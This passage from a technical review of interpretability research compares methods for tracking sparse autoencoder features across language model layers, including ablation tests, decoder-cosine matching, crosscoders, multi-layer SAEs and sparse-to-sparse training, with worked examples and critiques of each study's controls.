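4. Run the rest of the layer and check the target feature again.

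This gave 13,106 target features. For each, they compared four ways of choosing what to remove: the partner from the permutation, the top-1 cosine match, all five of the closest matches, and one of those five at random. They recorded how often the target switched off when it had an active predecessor, and how much its activation fell:

$$\text{activation change} = 1 - \frac{z_{\text{new}}}{z_{\text{old}}}$$

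A drop from 8 to 2, for example, gives 0.75, and a feature that turns off completely gives 1.

Choosing at random from the five closest matches sharply reduced the success rate, so Laptev and colleagues conclude that the top-1 match carries causal information. For MLP and attention predecessors, removing the top-1 match worked about as well as removing all five. But the five-match version found many more active predecessors, so the two success rates cover different sets of targets. Residual stream predecessors had the most influence.

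The random choice is a weak control. Subtracting an upstream feature lowers the target's pre-activation by the feature's activation times the decoder-to-encoder product, before attention and the MLP have any effect. Subtracting the same vector would do this even if the SAE had not learned it as a feature.

The top-1 match has the highest cosine by definition, so removing it should usually cause the largest drop. The experiment is good evidence that the direction persists through the layer, but weaker evidence that the match is the right feature. Removing a vector of the same length and at the same angle to the target would be a fairer comparison.

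In most cases, Laptev and colleagues had to remove all of a target's active predecessors to switch it off. Even with no active match left, a target was in many cases as likely to stay on as to switch off. When it stayed on, something other than the matched features was keeping it active, such as information that attention brings from another token. A few targets gained an active match in the attention output after an edit to the MLP output, which should be impossible because attention runs first in the layer. Laptev and colleagues attribute this to sporadic behaviour, but it suggests some noise in the measurement.

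### Ablation effects in GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues started from pairs with known similarity scores and measured whether higher scores went with larger effects. For each of their four measures, they divided the scores into ten bins and sampled ten feature pairs per bin at each of the 11 layer transitions. They encoded the upstream state, set one feature to zero, decoded the result and added back the SAE's reconstruction error. This leaves the state unchanged except for the missing feature:

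$$\left( \hat{h} - z_i d_i \right) + \left( h - \hat{h} \right) = h - z_i d_i$$

This is the same edit that Laptev and colleagues make when they subtract a feature's contribution, although the procedure looks different. The main difference is that they apply it at one token, while Balcells and colleagues process a whole batch.

The average effect on the downstream feature rose with the score for all four measures, but the relationship was weakest for Jaccard similarity. This may be partly because Jaccard similarity ignores how strongly features fire, though sufficiency and necessity ignore it too. Jaccard similarity is also low when a narrow feature feeds a much broader one, whereas sufficiency can still be close to 1.

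The effects are measured in raw activation units, which may hide part of the relationship. A downstream feature that drops from 50 to 0 shows ten times the effect of one that drops from 5 to 0, although both are completely switched off. Dividing each effect by the downstream feature's usual activation would make the pairs comparable.

Removing one feature at a time can miss causes when two upstream siblings have the same downstream effect. Suppose each adds 8 to a downstream pre-activation and the threshold is 5. Removing either one lowers the activation from 16 to 8, so the downstream feature stays on. This counts as a failed deactivation, although the relative activation change is 0.5. If the downstream feature instead depends on an MLP that responds fully to either sibling, removing one has no effect, and neither measure detects the cause. Removing both siblings together would reveal the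 cause in either case, and the pairs to test are easy to find because they share a downstream partner.

### Steering along a chain of matches

Laptev and colleagues also tested whether matches help control what a model writes. To suppress the theme of advanced physics, they started from ten features on topics such as dark matter and quantum theory, one at layer 3 and nine at layers 18 to 24. They followed the matches through the model, kept the features whose descriptions still fitted the theme, and reduced all of them while Gemma completed a sentence about problems in theoretical physics. GPT-4o mini scored each completion for coherence and presence of the theme.

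Reducing matched features at several layers worked better than reducing only the starting features and was less sensitive to the strength of the intervention. Amplifying features at several layers usually strengthened themes such as weddings or religion but could make the text less coherent. In a separate test with a research-methods theme, steering worked best at layer 5, although none of the starting features came from that layer.

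These results show that the matched features are relevant to the themes, but steering is an indirect test of the matches. The researchers selected features partly by reading their descriptions, and the multi-layer method changes more features than the baseline does. A better comparison would use the same number of features on the same theme, found by searching descriptions without matching.

### Transitions that cosine similarity misses

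All of these tests start with a match and check whether it has an effect. Droste and colleagues instead looked for strong effects and then checked whether matching by decoder cosine would have found them. They studied triples of a state feature s in the previous residual stream, an update feature u in the MLP output and a target feature t in the next residual stream.

They trained TopK SAEs with 33,024 features on Pythia-160M and ran 20 million tokens through layers 7 and 8. To measure what the MLP does to each target, they encoded the state after layer 8 twice, once as it was and once without the MLP's output. The difference between the two activations is the change that the MLP causes. They then scored each triple by how much more the two features predict together than separately:

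$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s, u] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[z_t]}{\mathrm{std}(z_t)}$$

Suppose the target's average activation is 0.1 over all tokens, 0.5 when s is active, 1.0 when u is active and 6 when both are. The numerator is then 6 − 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.1 = 4.6. If the two features only added their separate effects, the average with both active would be 1.4 and the score would be zero.

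A high score shows only a correlation, so the last step was an ablation. On tokens where s and u were both active, they removed u's contribution from the MLP output, encoded the changed residual stream and measured the change in the target's activation. They called an effect strong if the activation rose or fell by at least two of the target's standard deviations. A smaller run on Gemma 3 4B used Google's ready-made SAEs and tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples.

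| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma 3 4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples after filtering | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Triples tested by ablation | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

The two cosines in the table compare the target with the state feature and with the update feature. In Pythia, 70.2% of the triples with an update-target cosine of at least 0.7 had a strong effect, compared with about 14% of the rest. But only 3,211 triples reached that cosine, so selecting triples by this threshold would find few of the strong effects. In Gemma, ranking triples by update-target cosine and keeping the top 30,000 recovered 68.2% of the strong effects, while ranking by state-target cosine recovered 13.8%.

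The 88% applies to features that the MLP changes. Droste and colleagues kept only the strongest candidates at each token, ranked by the product of the state activation, the update activation and the change caused by the MLP. If the MLP does not change a target, this product is zero and the triple drops out. The atlas therefore rarely includes features that pass through the layer unchanged, which are the easiest to match by direction, so these figures do not show that cosine similarity mismatches features that persist.

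The state feature in a triple may be a condition that the MLP reads, like the Dallas feature in a computation that produces Austin, rather than an earlier version of the target. We would expect a low cosine in that case. The main ablation removes only the update feature, so it doesn't test whether the state feature affects the target. In a smaller experiment, Droste and colleagues removed state features and measured the effect on the update features. The effect passed the same two-deviation cut-off for 91.9% of 4,096 highly ranked pairs, which suggests that the MLP often responds to the state feature.

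The cut-off for a strong effect may be fairly lenient. With 100 of 33,024 features active per token, an average feature fires on 0.3% of tokens. If it fires at a constant strength of 10, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.55, so a drop of 1.1 counts as strong even though the target loses only 11% of its activation. Counting triples also gives extra weight to some links, because the same pair of update and target features counts once for every state feature that accompanies it.

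Despite these reservations, the result is a problem for using decoder matches to trace how features are created, because an MLP feature can strongly affect a target feature even when their decoder columns have low cosine similarity. An ablation or a score based on the downstream encoder is a better guide for this purpose than the best decoder cosine.

### Comparing the effects of two ablations

Showing that one feature influences another doesn't establish that they are the same feature. A stronger test is to remove each one separately and compare what happens to the model's output. Suvorikova and colleagues work out how this causal similarity relates to the cheaper measures for two features i and j at the same layer. If everything after that layer acted as a fixed linear map J, then

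$$\text{causal similarity} = \rho_{ij} \times \cos\left( J d_i, J d_j \right)$$

Here ρ is the similarity of the two features' activations, and the cosine compares their decoder columns after the rest of the model has transformed them. If ρ is 0.6 and the cosine is 0.9, the causal similarity is their product, 0.54. It can't exceed 0.6, however similar the transformed columns are.

The formula doesn't include the cosine between the original decoder columns. The later layers could turn two perpendicular columns into the same output change, or two similar columns into quite different changes. The formula is only approximate for real models, which aren't linear, but it explains why comparing directions alone can't show whether two features do the same job.

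*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* shows the problem in SAEs whose true features are known. It compares the cosine between a true feature and its closest SAE feature with how specifically ablating the SAE feature affects the true one. Over the 22 features tested in a good SAE and a deliberately bad one, the correlation between the cosine and the logarithm of this specificity was 0.66. In the bad SAE, ablation had no effect for 17 of the 22 matches because the matched SAE feature never fired when it should have. One of these matches had a cosine of 0.92. The good SAE also had two such matches, both with cosines above 0.9999.

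Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared ablations directly on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained SAEs from different seeds on the same layer, matched their features one-to-one by decoder cosine, and removed a feature and its match in separate runs. With δ as the change in the encoder's output after removing the feature and δ′ as the change after removing its match, the error of a pair is

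$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

The sums run over images that Li didn't use to train the SAEs. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. If removing the match has the same effect at half the size, the error is exactly 0.25, so the pair just passes.

Across three combinations of encoder, layer and SAE width, 12%, 41% and 70% of the matched pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features, or when the second SAE had random decoder directions, so a pass is very unlikely to happen by chance. But even pairs with closely matching weights could fail. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs with both decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7 failed.

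Li also found a cheaper check that predicts the outcome well. It uses the decoder cosine c, the cosine ρ between the two features' activations, and the ratio r of their overall activation strengths. The squared difference between what the two features add at the layer, relative to the size of the first feature's contribution, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2 r c \rho$$

If r is 1 and both cosines are 0.95, this gives 0.195, below the cut-off of 0.25. If both cosines are 0.9, it gives 0.38. Li added this check after seeing the first results, but it also did well on new images and a new sample of features. It mispredicted 23 to 34 of 2,560 pairs in each setting, while a rule based on the decoder and encoder cosines mispredicted 57 to 86.

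The formula uses only quantities that can be computed between two residual stream layers. It combines direction, timing and strength, so a pair that agrees on only one of them would fail. A researcher would have to correct r for the growth of the residual stream and choose a new cut-off, since Li's cut-off was for SAEs at the same layer.

The full ablation test is harder to apply across layers. Removing an upstream feature before a layer also removes anything the layer's attention and MLP would have computed from it, while removing its partner after the layer leaves those results in place. So even a perfectly persistent feature could have a large error. One fix would be to hold the layer's attention and MLP outputs at their original values while removing the upstream feature, so that the two ablations differ only in how each SAE represents the feature.

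## Training dictionaries whose features already correspond

All the methods so far start from two SAEs that were trained separately, and much of their difficulty comes from that separation. Researchers can instead train the dictionaries together so that their features correspond from the start. This requires a new training run and builds a particular definition of "the same feature" into the training objective.

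### One dictionary for every layer

The simplest design is the multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues, a single TopK SAE trained on all the layers. Each layer's activation vector for a token is a separate training example, so 1,000 tokens in a 12-layer model give 12,000 examples. Feature 500 has the same encoder row and decoder column at every layer, so finding its counterpart only requires checking whether feature 500 is also active at the adjacent layer.

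Lawson and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity spreads over the layers by computing the variance of the layer number, weighted by activation. Suppose a feature fires only after layer 3 on one token and only after layer 9 on another, equally strongly. The variance over both tokens is 9, but on each token alone it is 0. Across eight models and 10 million tokens, the variance for one feature averaged 54–88% of the variance for all features together. A feature's variance on a single token was only about 1–10% of its variance over all tokens.

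Features may spread across few layers on single tokens because the design assumes that a concept keeps the same direction throughout the model. Lawson and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, pre-trained linear maps that translate each layer's state into the last layer's coordinates. They applied the maps before the encoder and reversed them after the decoder. If a shift in coordinates had been hiding persistent features, those features should have become active at more layers. The spread on single tokens grew relative to each feature's total, but the spread over many tokens fell to 37–41% of the variance for all features. The maps were trained to predict the model's output, not to align features, so the test doesn't rule out drift in feature directions.

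Single-layer SAEs transfer poorly even to the next layer. In Pythia-70M, an SAE trained on layer 1 left 10% of the variance unexplained at layer 1 but 47% at layer 2. The multi-layer SAE left 11% and 12%, so sharing a dictionary reduced accuracy only slightly in this small model. It did worse on Gemma 2 2B, where it left 21% unexplained. Replacing the state with its reconstruction raised the next-word loss by 1.48 in that model, compared with 0.40 to 0.57 in the Pythia models.

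If a feature vanishes, its activation falls to zero at the later layer. The same happens if its direction turns too far from its decoder column, because a feature with a different index fires instead. When a feature splits, the general feature stops firing and narrower ones start, but the shared dictionary does not show that they are related. Finding that link still requires a measure based on when features fire, such as necessity, computed between features of the same dictionary at neighbouring layers.

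Training a multi-layer SAE takes about as much compute as training one SAE per layer on the same number of tokens. Most of the multi-layer SAEs took 12 to 24 hours to train on a single consumer GPU.

### One activation with a decoder for each layer

A crosscoder drops the assumption of fixed directions. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, describe a network that reads several layers at once and computes one activation per feature, then uses a separate decoder to reconstruct each layer:

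$$z = \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_l W_{enc}^{(l)} h^{(l)} + b_{enc} \right), \qquad \hat{h}^{(l)} = W_{dec}^{(l)} z + b_{dec}^{(l)}$$

Its loss adds up the reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty, where dᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is feature i's decoder column for layer l and λ sets the strength of the penalty:

$$\sum_l \lVert h^{(l)} - \hat{h}^{(l)} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_l \lVert d_i^{(l)} \rVert$$

Two layers share a feature in a multi-layer SAE if it has the same direction at both, and in a crosscoder if one activation pattern over the tokens helps reconstruct both, even if its directions differ. The length of a crosscoder feature's decoder column at each layer indicates where the feature is present. Column lengths of 0, 0.2, 1, 0.9 and 0.1 at five successive layers suggest a feature that forms at the third layer, persists through the fourth and has mostly gone by the fifth. These lengths are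 comparable only if every layer's activations have been scaled to a similar size before training.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the residual stream layers of an 18-layer model. Most features peaked at one layer and weakened on either side, often gradually, and many had long decoder columns at most layers. The directions of these columns were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, even where the columns remained long. This supports Balcells and colleagues' worry about decoder cosines in GPT-2 small, though Lindsey and colleagues present their results as preliminary.

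A crosscoder gives each feature one activation for all layers, so it can't show that the feature is active at layer 5 but not at layer 6 on a particular token. Lawson and colleagues abandoned a similar design for this reason. Column lengths describe the feature's average presence over the training text.

For a fixed total number of features, the crosscoder reached a much lower loss than separate SAEs, because one feature could replace a series of near-copies. At large compute budgets, however, it needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* that a crosscoder over L layers has about L times the parameters of a single SAE, and that it makes adjusting a feature at one chosen layer impractical. But for matching two neighbouring layers, L is only 2, so training a crosscoder takes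 about as much compute as training two SAEs of the same width. Small models need little compute even with every layer included. *Replication Crosscoder-Based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* reports that all training and experiments on TinyStories-33M took under an hour on one consumer GPU.

### When a short decoder column is misleading

A decoder column of length zero seems to show that a feature is absent from a layer, but the sparsity penalty can produce the same result for a feature that is present. Suppose a feature has strength s at one layer, and the crosscoder writes it with strength p, its activation times its column length. If nothing else represents the feature, training minimises

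$$(s - p)^2 + \lambda p$$

The minimum is at p = s − λ/2, or at p = 0 if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 4, a feature with strength 1.5 upstream and 10 downstream is encoded with strengths 0 and 8, so the layer in between appears to have created the feature when it only amplified it.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call this Complete Shrinkage in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They also describe Latent Decoupling, in which a crosscoder represents one shared feature as two features that fire together, each with a column on only one side. The penalty is the same either way because it adds up the column lengths. Between two layers, Latent Decoupling would make a persistent feature look like one that vanished and another that appeared.

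Minder and colleagues looked for both problems in a crosscoder that compared layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B with layer 13 of its chat version. For each of the 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, they used least squares to find how much of the feature's chat direction was left in the base model's reconstruction error, and divided this by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is absent from the base model, but some ratios reached about 0.5. A similar test on the reconstructions detects decoupling. Most of the 3,176 features failed at least one test.

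Training with BatchTopK instead of the penalty fixed this. It removes the direct pressure to shorten columns, and it discourages decoupled pairs because each pair takes up two of the limited active slots, while a shared feature takes up one. Most features that then appeared specific to the chat model passed both tests. Ranking features by inequality in column length also became informative. Adding the higher-ranked half of the chat-specific features to the base model's state closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's output over the first few tokens of a response, compared with 6% for the lower-ranked half.

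These experiments compare two models at one layer. The loss has the same form for two layers of one model, so the same problem should occur there, and the features that Lindsey and colleagues plotted by layer may extend over more layers than their column lengths suggest. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) already uses BatchTopK for a crosscoder over several layers.

Splits are harder to see than disappearances. A crosscoder can represent the toy layer's split of A2 into B2 and B3 with three features, one for each of A2, B2 and B3, or with two that already separate the tokens at the upstream layer:

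| Crosscoder feature | Fires on tokens | Upstream column | Downstream column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–8 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| 2 | 9–10 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.6, −0.8) |

Both versions reconstruct the two layers exactly and have the same sparsity penalty, but BatchTopK favours the two-feature version because it needs only one active feature per token. The general feature A2 then has no entry of its own, and the split appears only as two features with the same upstream column. Searching a crosscoder for such pairs would recover splits, and searching for pairs with the same downstream column would recover mergers.

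### Training each layer's code to predict the next

Kaneko and colleagues propose a looser constraint, sparse-to-sparse feature learning (S2S). Each layer has its own dictionary, and training pushes its active features to predict the next dictionary's active features. The encoder for layer t reads the state entering the layer, and the decoder predicts the state leaving it, so each dictionary works like a transcoder for a whole layer.

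Training has two phases. In the first, every dictionary except the last learns to predict the next residual stream state, using 64 active features per token. The last learns to reproduce the model's next-word probabilities. The second phase allows only 32 active features and goes backward from the last layer. The last dictionary keeps its target, and each earlier one minimises

$$\mathcal{L}^{(t)} = \left\lVert \hat{z}^{(t+1)} - z^{(t+1)} \right\rVert^2, \qquad \hat{z}^{(t+1)} = \text{TopK}\left( W_{enc}^{(t+1)} \hat{h}^{(t+1)} + b_{enc}^{(t+1)} \right)$$

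Here z⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ is the next dictionary's code for the true state, and ẑ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ is its code for the predicted state. The next dictionary stays frozen. If the true code has activation 5 on feature 7 and 2 on feature 9, and the predicted code has only activation 4 on feature 7, the loss is (5 − 4)² + (2 − 0)² = 5.

Kaneko and colleagues tested S2S on GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They used four measures of correspondence between neighbouring layers. The top-5 share is the part of a feature's decoder-to-encoder coupling that goes to its five strongest successors. The effective number of successors uses entropy to summarise the whole distribution, so a feature coupled equally to 16 others scores 16. R² measures how well a linear map predicts one layer's pre-activations from those of the layer before on new text, and CKA measures how similar the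 overall patterns of pre-activations are. These are the results for GPT-2 Large:

| Method | Top-5 share | Effective successors | R² | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.23 | 45 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| One shared encoder, separate decoders | 0.21 | 51 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Crosscoder | 0.37 | 22 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| S2S | 0.55 | 13 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Averaged over the eight models, S2S had a top-5 share of 0.54 and an R² of 0.59, compared with 0.22 and 0.31 for ordinary SAEs. The shared encoder did worse than separate SAEs, so giving features the same index at every layer does not by itself make the layers correspond.

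Kaneko and colleagues caution that all four measures overlap with the training objective, so high scores mainly confirm that the training worked. One of their controls shows that the top-5 share can be misleading. They trained an unrestricted map directly from one layer's code to the next, and it reached a top-5 share of 0.77. Its R² was only 0.31, slightly below the 0.32 they got by assuming that the layer changes nothing.

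The comparison with ordinary SAEs is also uneven, because an S2S decoder already predicts the next encoder's input, while an SAE's decoder reconstructs the state before the layer. A fairer control for GPT-2 Large had the same two training phases but kept predicting the dense state in the second phase. Its top-5 share was 0.31 and its R² was 0.37, so most of the gain comes from predicting the sparse code.

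Kaneko and colleagues treat steering and ablation as their main independent evidence. When the methods were compared at equal amounts of change to the model's output, S2S gave the largest gains in 15 of 16 tests of steering towards a sentiment or a truthful answer. In a small test of whether matched features share a meaning, one language model described 50 features per method and their strongest successors, and another judged whether the descriptions expressed the same concept. It judged that they did for 72% of S2S pairs, 48% of pairs from SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, and 2% of random pairs.

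S2S can represent splits and mergers because a feature may have several successors. In GPT-2 Large, one speech feature split into features for content and attribution, which received 22% and 18% of its coupling. A local-syntax feature gradually lost its successor, as the largest share of its coupling fell from 17% to 7%.

However, S2S dictionaries probably under-represent features that the model stops using after one layer. Such features help little in predicting the next layer's code, so training does little to preserve them. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that the design may suppress features that contribute less to the second-phase objective. A count of disappearing features in these dictionaries would therefore likely be too low.

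### When existing dictionaries are the better choice

Matching existing SAEs is the obvious choice when a researcher wants to use a public suite such as Gemma Scope. Features in a newly trained dictionary have new indices, so existing descriptions of Gemma Scope features and experiments on them would not apply to the new features unless the two sets were matched first.

Training S2S on Gemma 2 2B took 12.3 hours on one A100 GPU, compared with 8.2 for ordinary SAEs. Because the second phase starts at the last layer, studying layers 5 and 6 also requires training the dictionaries for every later layer. A two-layer crosscoder avoids this extra training, and decoder matching of public SAEs needs no training.

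Separate dictionaries are also better for measuring how much a layer changes the model's features. Joint training can hide a split, as in the toy crosscoder, or favour features that have successors, as in S2S. Separately trained SAEs have no built-in correspondence, so agreement between them is stronger evidence that a feature persists. Training them separately does add noise, which Lindsey and colleagues note may make it difficult to group features afterwards. The same-layer control can measure that noise, but it is harder to separate a correspondence built into the objective from the model's own structure.
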